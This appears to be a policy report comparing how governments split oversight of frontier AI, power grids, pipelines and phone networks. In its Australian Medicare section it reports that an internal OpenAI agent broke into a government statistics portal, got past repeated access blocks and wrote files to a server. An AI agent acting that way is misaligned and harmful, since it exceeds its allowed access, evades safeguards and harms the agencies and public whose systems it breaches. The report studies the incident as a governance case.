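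The export ban is the best candidate for a failure caused by fragmentation. If Bailey is right about the older models, a tester working with the export lawyers could have told them that the reported weakness was not new. But Fall had received a briefing, and Lutnick had authority over both Fall's office and the bureau. The officials who made the decision already had access to the testers' evidence and seem to have given it little weight. Merging the two offices would not have changed how much weight they gave it.

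The Pentagon designation is a different kind of failure. It shows how agencies with separate powers can pursue conflicting policies, since the White House wanted Anthropic's cooperation while Hegseth's lawyers were arguing that the company could not be trusted. But the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, so the same conflict existed within a single department. The president could also have told the Pentagon to withdraw the designation once he no longer believed that Anthropic was a threat.

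The British comparison is only weak evidence that fragmentation was to blame for how US agencies handled the cryptographic findings. Horne's centre handles both secret intelligence and public advice, whereas in Washington the NSA advises military networks and NIST sets civilian standards. That may be why no American agency felt responsible for explaining the findings to everyone. But the two countries also differ in law and money, and the Americans had to manage the original disclosure while considering two companies and a nervous market. An instruction from above to say as little as possible would have produced much the same result.

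### Law, money or choice?

Several of these events look more like failures of law. Bailey argues that the country cannot reliably measure how risky a model is, has not settled how to respond, and lacks an institution designed for either job. He wants rules on who decides, on what evidence, and with what notice and right of appeal. Such rules would have helped in June, when Anthropic and OpenAI could not find out what they had to fix. Congress has considered a House bill that would write CAISI's role into statute and raise its funding to $20 million, and a broader draft that would authorise $100 million. A statute would also have made CAISI harder to sideline, so the lack of one partly explains what happened to it.

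A shortage of money and staff is only a partial explanation. CAISI is tiny, but it seems to have tested Mythos 5 before the ban, so a lack of capacity did not keep its findings out of the decision. A lack of resources may better explain CISA's absence. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. An agency in that condition has less to contribute to a task force. But the administration chose those cuts, so if they explain CISA's absence, the White House is still the underlying cause.

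Deliberate choices explain more of what happened in 2026 than fragmentation does. The White House removed CAISI's head, silenced the centre and preferred a voluntary accord to rules. According to Curi, Kupor and other officials favour a voluntary approach because they believe outside audits and reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional oversight, presumably because a company that hides a bad audit from investors risks being sued. That risk is a real incentive, but securities law protects investors, whose losses may be much smaller than the public's.

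The weakness in this reading is that the White House did not make one consistent choice. Bessent and Wiles encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried that it would slow development or reduce competition. Fragmentation probably contributed, because the June order left several departments with a claim to frontier AI and nobody clearly in charge, so each faction could work through whichever department it had influence over. This helps explain why policy was erratic, but not why it was light, since nearly everyone involved, including the president, wanted light policy.

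Administration officials also defend the division itself, telling Gold that involving the cyber director's office, Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon is the right approach for a technology that touches so many industries. This is sensible for overseeing the *uses* of AI, because a bank supervisor understands lending software better than a central AI office would. But of the agencies they named, only the Treasury has close ties to a particular industry, and the regulators of hospitals, power grids and phone networks are missing. Industry expertise is also not enough to decide whether a developer should release a general-purpose model that any industry, or any criminal, could use.

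## How do the European Union, China and other governments divide the work?

The European Union has had a law written for frontier AI since 2024, while the US government was still handling it largely without one in 2026. The EU's AI Act divides supervision according to what a company makes. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished products and services that companies build on such models. If an employer in Madrid ranks job applicants with software built on a language model, a Spanish authority supervises the software and the Commission supervises the model.

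### The AI Office's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. For the first year the Commission had no power to fine a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

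- demand documents and other information;
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers were only four months old in December 2026, which is too short a time to judge them by results.

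The Act does not apply to AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, and it may not apply to a model that a developer uses purely for its own internal processes. The unsold research model in the invented country could therefore fall outside the AI Office's authority too, because of the law's scope rather than the division of work among agencies. Intelligence work also remains with the member states, so the office depends on national security services for any secret warning about a model.

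### Late national authorities

Each of the 27 member states had to name its national authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Counts of how many missed it vary because some governments, including Germany's, had announced a choice that their parliaments had not yet enacted. In September 2025, Italy passed a law giving the work to its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency. Ireland named 15 existing bodies that month and planned a new office to coordinate them. Spain had already created a specialised AI agency.

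The Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, had applied since February 2025, but in states that still had no authority, nobody was responsible for enforcing them. The delay mattered less for frontier AI, because the AI Office supervises the models wherever their developers sell them.

### A frontier model inside a medical device

The division of powers between Brussels and the member states matters more when a danger falls under both. Suppose a manufacturer builds a device that reads hospital scans using another company's frontier model, and the device starts to miss tumours. The national authority for medical devices can take the device off the market under existing product law, but it cannot recall the model, which may have the same fault in a hundred other products. The AI Office can restrict the model, but reports of missed tumours go to the device authority first.

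In such cases, the Act lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This arrangement is stronger than the one for American grid data, where no rule provides for sharing. Its weaknesses are that the AI Office decides what is relevant and that the national authority has no matching duty to inform the AI Office, although in this example the national authority would have the first warning. The Act's requirements for AI in medical devices do not start before August 2027, so the procedure matters little to device regulators for now.

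When one company makes both the model and the system, as with most popular chatbots, the AI Office can supervise both. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the office the sole supervisor in these cases, which would remove an overlap with national authorities. But the proposal made an exception for products under EU product safety law, so the hospital device would still have two supervisors even if one company had built all of it.

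### China's ministries and the missing evaluator

China has no single AI statute like the EU's, and more bodies have a claim on the subject. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing for the planned US–Chinese talks on AI safety, describes who does what:

| Body | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data security; clears generative AI services |
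| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, investment and computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Public Security (the police) | Network security rules for companies, and cybercrime |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and threats to the state |
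| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links research institutes that work on AI safety |

CnAISDA, which its founders unveiled around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. Unlike the American and British testing institutes, it is not a government agency and does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can examine an AI model and keep it from the public. By Asia Society's own account, developers of foundational language models must undergo security assessments, and generative AI services get clearance mainly through the CAC's filing and registration system. The American testing centre has never had a comparable power. Asia Society concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", but the CAC is one if the phrase means a body with these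 powers.

Seven government bodies jointly issued the rules behind the CAC's assessments in 2023, and they cover only services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A 2024 technical document for the assessments lists 31 risks, nearly all about what a model says, such as political content, discrimination or false advertising. Developers are expected to prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. These can reveal that a chatbot will discuss a forbidden subject, but not that the same model can break into a power company's network.

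China's AI safety framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and it grades risks by severity. A national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response centre published the second version in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. But the people who could test for these dangers mostly work at institutes that cannot order developers to do anything, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Asia Society thinks these institutes also lack the ties to police and security bodies that classified testing would require.

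The claim therefore seems right about dangerous capabilities but wrong about evaluation in general. China has a compulsory check and a published list of frontier risks, but has not visibly connected the two. Doing so might be easier than in Washington, where Congress would have to create the compulsory check. However, this evidence comes from outside observers of a secretive system, and the Ministry of State Security may be testing models secretly.

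Fragmentation in Beijing is also partly deliberate. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" because Xi Jinping has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting AI under one chain of command. Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest associates, sits on the party commission above the CAC, so the CAC's threat assessments probably reach the top leadership quickly. But an agency would have to detect an AI system's hacking ability before anyone could warn the leadership about it.

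### Japan, South Korea and India

Three other Asian governments have placed a coordinating body above their ministries, with differing amounts of authority.

Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all the other cabinet ministers belong to. It can ask ministries for information and cooperation, but the act gives it no separate power to issue orders. That may hardly matter inside government, because the headquarters' members run the ministries and the cabinet adopts the national AI plan. The act is weaker in dealing with companies because it sets no penalties for developers, so even a well-coordinated government would have to ask them to cooperate.

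South Korea's president chairs the national AI strategy committee, which can decide on the national plan and make recommendations to ministries, but the ministries keep the legal powers over companies. The science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It also funds the research institute that houses the government's AI safety testers, so expertise and legal power are closer together in Korea than in the United States. The ministry's power is modest, since fines only go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

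India's coordinating group, chaired by the minister for electronics and information technology, is based on guidelines rather than an act. It can bring regulators together and press them to agree, but a ministry or regulator that declines keeps its statutory powers and can act independently.

A head of government who serves as chair can settle a dispute between ministries, but can't act on a warning that never reaches the chair, as happened in Australia in 2026.

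### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June, OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The AI Incident Database adds that the agent got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. Nobody has found that it obtained personal Medicare records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have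 compromised three other government systems.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence agency |
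| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The breach is public after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes it at the United Nations |

News of what OpenAI's agent had done took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the agent's actions, then waited at least 29 more before telling anyone in Australia. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

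OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's response. The company found the breach while reviewing past training and testing after the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The lack of a contact in government is a poor excuse, because Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the incident.

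Australian law gave OpenAI little reason to report the incident quickly. The country had no incident-reporting duty written for AI developers. Its data breach scheme requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator when a leak of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, but OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen personal information. Services Australia also had no legal power to make outside companies report breaches to it. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* described this gap in December 2025, in its coverage of an audit by the national audit office (ANAO). The ANAO also advised regulators to share information about breaches at third parties.

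The same audit found that Services Australia was slow to report its own problems. It reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator over seven years, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning about the breach. In September 2026 it moved faster, but its security staff took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email and did not start checking the flaw until after the weekend. These delays all occurred within one agency, as did its failure to detect the intrusion in June.

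The handover between agencies took at most four of the 92 days, from 15 to 19 September. Services Australia told the signals directorate promptly once it had confirmed the flaw, but the government's AI specialists did not hear of it for another four days. The staff who handled the email seem to have treated it as a report of a software vulnerability, understandably, because it arrived in an inbox for such reports. Someone at the AI Safety Institute might have seen at once that the attacker was the unusual part.

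Fragmentation passes the first of the three tests, because an agency held the warning, and arguably passes the second, but it does badly on the third. A single body under the same law would still have heard nothing before 10 September. Services Australia had begun repairs by 14 September, so the lost days caused no known harm, though they could have caused a great deal if the agent had still been active.

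Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese commissioned a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran it with five other bodies, including Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, so agencies were partly examining their own conduct. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers topics including reporting duties, escalation and information sharing between agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not release the findings at that point. The review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and called for options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm.

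The government went further the same day by announcing a dedicated regulator and, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, "significant penalties". White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists the planned duties for frontier developers, which include risk assessments, outside evaluation of models and incident reports to the government. Legislation is due in 2027. These plans address the larger part of the delay, which came from the company. They also add an agency, so the law will need to settle whether a developer's report goes to the regulator, the signals directorate or both, and how soon the other agencies see it.

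A deadline like the one in the European code of practice for general-purpose models could speed up reporting. Under the code, which OpenAI has signed, a developer should submit a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI took at least 29 days in the Australian case. Even the European rule might not have covered this agent, however, if it ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally.

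### Scoring countries on coordination

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), systematically compares governments' preparations in 24 countries: 13 high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer ones. The team divided readiness into 22 indicators, and the indicators into 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. It then looked for public evidence of each fact up to 31 August 2026. Each country received a grade of S (the highest), A, B, C or D on each indicator. The team did not calculate overall scores or rank countries.

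One indicator covers coordination across agencies. It depends on seven facts:

- the country has a national coordinating body or a lead department;
- that body has written responsibilities or procedures;
- some regulator has legal powers over AI;
- a national AI safety institute or an equivalent exists;
- the coordinating body has published decisions or other results since 2024;
- the regulator has published guidance, reports or enforcement decisions since 2024;
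- several departments have issued rules or taken action together.

An S grade requires all seven. More than half the countries earned an S or an A, which the team describes as "relatively stable arrangements". Of the six areas studied, countries did best on institutions, but they did worse on the practical work that institutions are supposed to do. Only around a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, about 40% for emergency response and review, and fewer than 30% for warning other countries and holding joint exercises.

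A country can earn an A for coordination with a lead department, a regulator with legal powers and one published piece of guidance, none of which involves two agencies working together. Another route to an A does require joint action, but the published proportion of A grades does not separate the two routes. A high grade is therefore good evidence that a government has set up the institutions, but weak evidence that a warning would get through them.

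Secrecy affects the grades as well. Qiao and colleagues count an arrangement as absent if they find no public evidence of it, though they acknowledge that it may still exist. Two agencies that share classified findings every week could therefore score below two that issue a joint press release once a year. The team also has some stake in the subject, because one of its leaders, Zeng Yi, heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and China is among the countries it graded. The team reduces this concern by publishing its criteria and avoiding a ranking.

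Above all, the study does not test whether countries with better grades find dangers sooner or suffer less harm. Australia was in the sample, and the study's cut-off date fell after OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach but before the Australian government knew of it. The study could record that Australia had a cyber coordinator and an AI safety institute, but not that news of the breach would take nine days to reach them. A drill would measure such delays directly by sending one agency a realistic warning without notice and timing how long it takes to reach an official who can act on it.

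## What did split oversight do to the security of pipelines, power grids and phone networks?

Pipelines, power grids and phone networks have a longer record of shared oversight than frontier AI. The US government has at some point changed the rules or the arrangement of agencies in each of these industries, which allows a comparison of what happened before and after. Oversight was usually split between a sector regulator, which understood the industry and could sometimes give orders, and the security agencies, which understood the attackers.

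### How the grid got binding rules

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, some for four days, and the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) attributes the blackout to operator error, line maintenance problems and a lack of reactive power in one Ohio utility's service area. Reactive power keeps a grid's voltage steady.

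Before the 2003 blackout, compliance with NERC's reliability standards was voluntary. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. Its main recommendation was to make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties. There had been plenty of warning. The task force's follow-up, *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), describes the causes as "strikingly similar to those of earlier outages".

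While Congress was still debating a law, FERC tried to do more with its existing powers. In April 2004 it announced that it would interpret "good utility practice", a phrase in the standard terms for using transmission lines, to include compliance with NERC's standards. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then gave the standards a firmer basis by making them binding once FERC approved them.

Although hackers did not cause the blackout, 13 of the inquiry's 46 recommendations concerned physical and computer security, so the reform covered cybersecurity too. NERC had a temporary cyber standard in place from August 2003, and its board accepted a permanent set in May 2006. FERC approved eight mandatory standards on 18 January 2008, nearly four and a half years after the blackout, in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* notes that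 the commission told NERC to make significant changes to them at the same time.

The three tests suggest that the problem here was a missing law. The industry and the government both knew of the danger, but no federal agency had clear authority to make utilities follow the standards, and a single agency under the same law would have had the same difficulty. When Congress made the standards binding, it left most of the division in place. States still regulate local power lines, and the Energy and Homeland Security departments both kept a role in protecting the grid.

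### Pipelines had a lead agency

Pipeline security went to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly to protect air travel. Its founding law made it responsible for security in every mode of transport, including pipelines. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), an audit of TSA's pipeline work, describes what the other agencies did:

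- The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, in the Transportation Department, regulated pipeline safety.
- The Department of Energy led on cybersecurity for the energy sector.
- FERC decided the routes and rates of interstate gas pipelines but had no authority over their security.
- A cyber centre in the Department of Homeland Security, later part of CISA, took reports of attacks and sent out warnings.

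The agencies had settled the most important boundary in a 2006 agreement, which made TSA the lead for pipeline security and left safety to the Transportation Department. TSA also had legal power. A 2007 law told the Department of Homeland Security to send pipeline operators security recommendations, and to issue regulations if it considered them appropriate. TSA published voluntary guidelines in 2011 and issued no regulations. Pipeline security was therefore not strictly a gap in oversight, since one agency had both the responsibility for it and the power to regulate it.

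Split oversight left very few people responsible for pipeline security. According to GAO, TSA's pipeline branch had 14 staff in 2013, one in 2014 and six in each of the next four years to oversee more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline. In 2014 it did none of its reviews of companies' security policies. Officials blamed the drop in reviews around that time on a reorganisation and travel restrictions during federal budget cuts. The branch was still using a 2014 risk ranking whose description did not specifically account for cyber threats.

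The guidelines also let operators decide for themselves which of their facilities were critical, and those running at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had decided that none were. GAO thought unclear definitions might be partly to blame. Six of the ten operators it interviewed said TSA's level of cyber expertise might limit its ability to review their defences.

GAO also found that seven of the ten operators had waited a long time for security clearances or knew of others who had. TSA officials acknowledged that these delays could hold up warnings to companies without cleared staff. Merging agencies would not have helped, because the barrier was between the government and the companies.

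In June 2018 two FERC commissioners, a Republican and a Democrat, argued publicly that voluntary standards for gas pipelines were no longer enough and that Congress should move responsibility from TSA to an agency that understood energy, such as the Department of Energy. By then FERC had ten years' experience with mandatory cyber standards, but it could not apply them to pipelines. That power belonged to TSA, which had little experience with such standards.

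### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered that criminals had encrypted data on its business computers and were demanding a ransom. They had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company paid them about $4.4 million. It also shut down the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it five days later, by which time drivers across the Southeast had emptied many petrol stations.

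In 2018, TSA officials told GAO that no operator had ever declined a voluntary review. But before the attack, Colonial put off a cybersecurity review that TSA had requested, citing the pandemic and a move to a new headquarters. Nobody knows whether the reviewers would have found the old account. TSA could only keep asking, because it had never used its power to make such reviews compulsory.

The agencies passed on news of the attack itself quickly. Colonial called the FBI, which told CISA on its own initiative. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, later told senators he did not think the company would have contacted his agency directly.

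About three weeks after the attack, TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity directive for pipelines. Operators had to report incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines. DHS records that they also had to draw up "a plan and timeline for remediation" of any gaps. Another directive in July required specific protective measures. TSA issued both under a power it had held since 2001, which lets it skip the usual public consultation in urgent cases. Such directives lapse after 90 days unless a board of officials from several departments ratifies them. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) shows that the board approved the July directive on 17 August, 29 days after TSA issued it, so getting several departments to agree did not delay the rules.

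TSA found it harder to write good rules. Operators objected to the July directive, and TSA had to make it more flexible, according to The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines*. TSA (2022) announced the revision the following July, saying that it focused on results instead of prescribing methods and that CISA and the industry had contributed. An agency with more cyber specialists might have written a workable directive the first time.

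The directives have since become a semi-permanent system. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by a company that sells industrial security, lists what the version of May 2025 required operators to do:

- identify the computer systems that matter most,
- separate networks from each other,
- control who has access, and
- monitor continuously for intruders.

Separating networks is directly relevant to the Colonial attack, which hit business computers and stopped the flow of fuel. DHS has extended the requirements a year at a time, and TSA's January 2026 notice, *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*, provides for them to continue. In November 2024 TSA also proposed permanent regulations, which it could have done at any time under the 2007 law.

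### How much the pair of cases can prove

The grid and the pipelines look like a natural experiment, since the same country protected two kinds of energy network in different ways. This is how they stood on the eve of the Colonial attack:

| | Power grid | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who set cyber rules | NERC wrote them and FERC approved them | TSA |
| What the law provided | A 2005 act created a system of mandatory standards | A 2007 act allowed regulations if the department thought them appropriate |
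| Type of rules | Binding standards, first approved in 2008 | Voluntary guidelines, first issued in 2011 |
| Other federal agencies involved | Energy, Homeland Security | Energy, Homeland Security, Transportation, FERC |

Several agencies shared oversight in each industry, so the number of agencies cannot explain why only the power grid had binding rules. Comparing the two industries gives much better evidence about binding rules than about fragmentation, but even that evidence is limited. The grid standards focus on the systems that keep the grid running, whereas Colonial's attackers got into its business network, so the standards might not have covered a similar attack on a power company. A single attack on one pipeline company is also weak evidence about which industry was safer.

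Power companies also had more reason than pipeline companies to accept regulation. A failure at one power company can black out its neighbours, as happened in 2003, so every utility has an interest in making the others follow the rules. A pipeline company has less to fear from a rival's poor security.

The Colonial case clearly meets only some of the tests for blaming split oversight. TSA had the power to act, GAO had published a detailed warning in 2018, and two members of another regulator had said the rules were too weak. It is harder to show that the division of work stopped TSA from acting. The 2006 agreement made TSA the lead, nothing suggests that it was waiting for another agency, and it issued binding rules within weeks once it came under political pressure. A lack of staff and a preference for voluntary guidelines better explain its earlier inaction.

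The remaining argument for blaming fragmentation is that Congress gave one agency power over pipelines while others had the experience of regulating energy. If FERC had held TSA's powers and budget, it might well have acted sooner, judging by how far it stretched its own authority in 2004. But that would have meant giving the job to a different agency, and TSA's trouble came partly from having too many jobs. Its officials told GAO that they had a detailed plan for assigning staff to airport passenger screening, but no such plan for the agency as a whole. TSA's small pipeline office had to compete with the airports for attention. Giving frontier AI to a large agency with another main purpose would carry the same risk.

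### Team Telecom and the Chinese carriers

Oversight of foreign phone companies is a stronger case, because one agency had the legal power, others understood the danger, and nobody was responsible for the result. A company needs the FCC's authorisation to carry calls between the United States and other countries. From the late 1990s the FCC referred applicants with substantial foreign ownership to an informal group of officials from Justice, Defense and, later, Homeland Security, which became known as Team Telecom. The group could tell the FCC it had no objection, negotiate a security agreement with the applicant, or advise the FCC to refuse. It had no statute of its own and no deadline, and the FCC normally waited for its advice.

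In June 2020 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a bipartisan report on the oversight of Chinese state-owned carriers, some of which had operated in the United States for nearly 20 years. China Telecom's American subsidiary signed a security agreement in 2007, but officials visited the company only twice in more than a decade to check compliance. China Unicom's subsidiary had no security agreement at all, so Team Telecom had no terms to enforce. Team Telecom's departments had only a handful of staff on this work. The FCC's authorisations did not expire, and the commission did not review them periodically to see whether the risk had changed.

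New applicants could wait years for a decision. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied in 2011, the security departments recommended refusal in 2018, and the FCC refused in 2019. This delay did not harm security, because China Mobile could not offer the service while it waited, but the same slowness let carriers that already had authorisations keep operating.

President Trump replaced the informal group with a formal committee by executive order on 4 April 2020, two months before the Senate report. The attorney general chairs it, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are the other members. The committee has 120 days for an initial review of an application and another 90 if it needs a closer look. The clock starts only when the chair decides that the applicant has answered the committee's questions, so the wait can be much longer than 210 days. The committee can also review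 existing licences, which addresses the weakness that mattered most with the Chinese carriers. The FCC still makes the final decision.

Five days after the order, the security departments and several others recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's authorisation. The FCC did so in October 2021, and in early 2022 it revoked the authorisations of China Unicom and two smaller carriers owned by the Chinese state, Pacific Networks and ComNet. A federal appeals court upheld the China Telecom revocation in December 2022.

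The phone network cases pass the first two tests more convincingly than anything in the record of pipelines or the grid. The FCC could revoke a licence, and the security departments had the intelligence and, in China Telecom's case, an agreement to enforce. But the FCC left security questions to those departments, which had no duty to return to old cases and could only make recommendations. This fits well with Buzbee's description of regulators who each leave a shared problem to the others.

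The comparison with a single body weakens the case against split oversight. The communications law was the same before and after April 2020, so a clear lead and a deadline seem to explain some of the change in results. But officials could hardly have prepared the case against China Telecom in five days, so most of that work must have been done under the old arrangement, which had also produced the refusal of China Mobile. Washington had become far more hostile to Chinese technology companies by then. In the early 2000s, when the carriers got their authorisations, it had been encouraging trade with China, and a single agency would have been under the same policy. It seems that politics started the revocations and that the committee made officials less likely to forget about a licence again.

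The revocations left a smaller gap unrelated to coordination between agencies. They cover only phone services that need the FCC's authorisation. A carrier that has lost its authorisation can still run a data centre in the United States or exchange internet traffic with other networks there, because the part of communications law that requires authorisation does not clearly cover those businesses.

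### Salt Typhoon

Although the United States kept Chinese carriers out, investigators found in 2024 that a group working for the Chinese state, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of major American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The intruders collected records of who called whom, listened to the calls of a small number of politicians and officials, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, notes that the current president was among the targets and that people have described the breach as the "worst telecommunications hack in our nation's history" (Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*). By August 2025 the FBI had warned that the campaign had reached 80 countries, according to a news report cited in an FCC document.

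Sharing between agencies seems to have helped expose the intrusion. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that her staff had spotted the same hackers in federal networks before anyone knew they had breached phone companies. She said the discovery helped law enforcement examine servers the hackers were renting, which led investigators to the wider campaign. Easterly had an interest in making her agency look good, but no published evidence contradicts her account.

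CISA has had an unclassified report on the weak security of American phone networks since 2022 and declined for years to publish it. Senator Ron Wyden blocked a nominee for CISA director over this in 2025. It is not publicly known whether the FCC saw the report at the time. If it did not, split oversight would be partly responsible for the FCC missing a useful warning, though the FCC already knew from other sources that phone networks were vulnerable.

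For years the FCC had relied mainly on voluntary security practices that it developed with the carriers. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it tried to base a binding duty on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires phone companies to build in a way for police to carry out wiretaps. The law also requires carriers to prevent anyone from starting a wiretap without proper authority. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025) explains that the FCC's ruling interpreted this requirement to mean that carriers must secure their networks against unlawful access in general, and suggested that a carrier neglecting certain basic practices could be breaking the law. The FCC also proposed rules requiring companies to write plans for managing cyber risks and certify each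 year that they had done so.

Three trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider in February 2025. By then the commission had a Republican chairman, Brendan Carr, and on 20 November it voted two to one along party lines to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal (USTelecom, *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA*, 2025; Bloomberg Law, *FCC Rescinds Biden-Era Cyber Rule Meant to Address Salt Typhoon*, 2025). In its official notice, the FCC (2025) said that the ruling had misconstrued CALEA and that the proposed requirements were ineffective. In a press release the same day, the FCC (2025) added that months of talks with carriers had already led them to strengthen their security.

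The legal objection has some force. A provision about who may switch on a wiretap is a narrow basis for a duty to protect an entire network, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024. The claim that the rules were unnecessary is weaker, because it depends on what the carriers told the FCC, which outsiders cannot check. Gomez objects that Salt Typhoon showed how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses, and voluntary promises do little to change those incentives. The FCC's fact sheet for the reversal, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), cites other "targeted and legally appropriate" rules and enforcement, but these fall short of a general security standard for phone companies.

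It is hard to say who is now responsible for preventing the next such breach. The trade associations promised to keep working with four bodies, whose roles are roughly these:

| Body | What it does about the security of phone networks | Can it set a general security standard for carriers? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Gives advice, shares warnings and helps after attacks | No |
| FBI | Investigates intrusions | No |
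| NSA | Collects intelligence on foreign hackers and publishes technical guidance | No |
| FCC | Licenses carriers and regulates some aspects of security | Disputed, and its majority has declined to |

The Department of Homeland Security disbanded its Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, before the board finished its inquiry into Salt Typhoon. That leaves phone carriers with most of the responsibility for securing their networks, and no federal agency is accountable if they neglect it.

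Fragmentation explains only part of this. The agencies shared what they knew about the hackers, and merging all four would not have changed what CALEA means. A merged agency with the same leadership could have made the same decision in November. But its staff might have had to weigh wiretap access against security, which separate agencies now handle. The FBI needs phone companies to maintain wiretap systems, which attract foreign spies, but it does not have to set or enforce the rules that would protect those systems.

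Britain divides this work between agencies and still has binding rules. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, Ofcom can fine a phone company up to 10% of its turnover for failing to protect its network, and the National Cyber Security Centre supplies the technical advice. The centre has reported activity by the same Chinese campaign in the UK, so the law has not kept the hackers out entirely. But Ofcom is clearly responsible for acting if a carrier ignores a known weakness.

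## Did national cyber centres and cyber directors close the gaps?

In 2016 the British government merged several teams of cybersecurity specialists to form the centre inside GCHQ that advises Ofcom on phone networks. Responsibility for cybersecurity was similarly fragmented in the United States, but the government left its agencies where they were, and in 2021 Congress created the post of a White House director to coordinate them.

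### Britain before the merger

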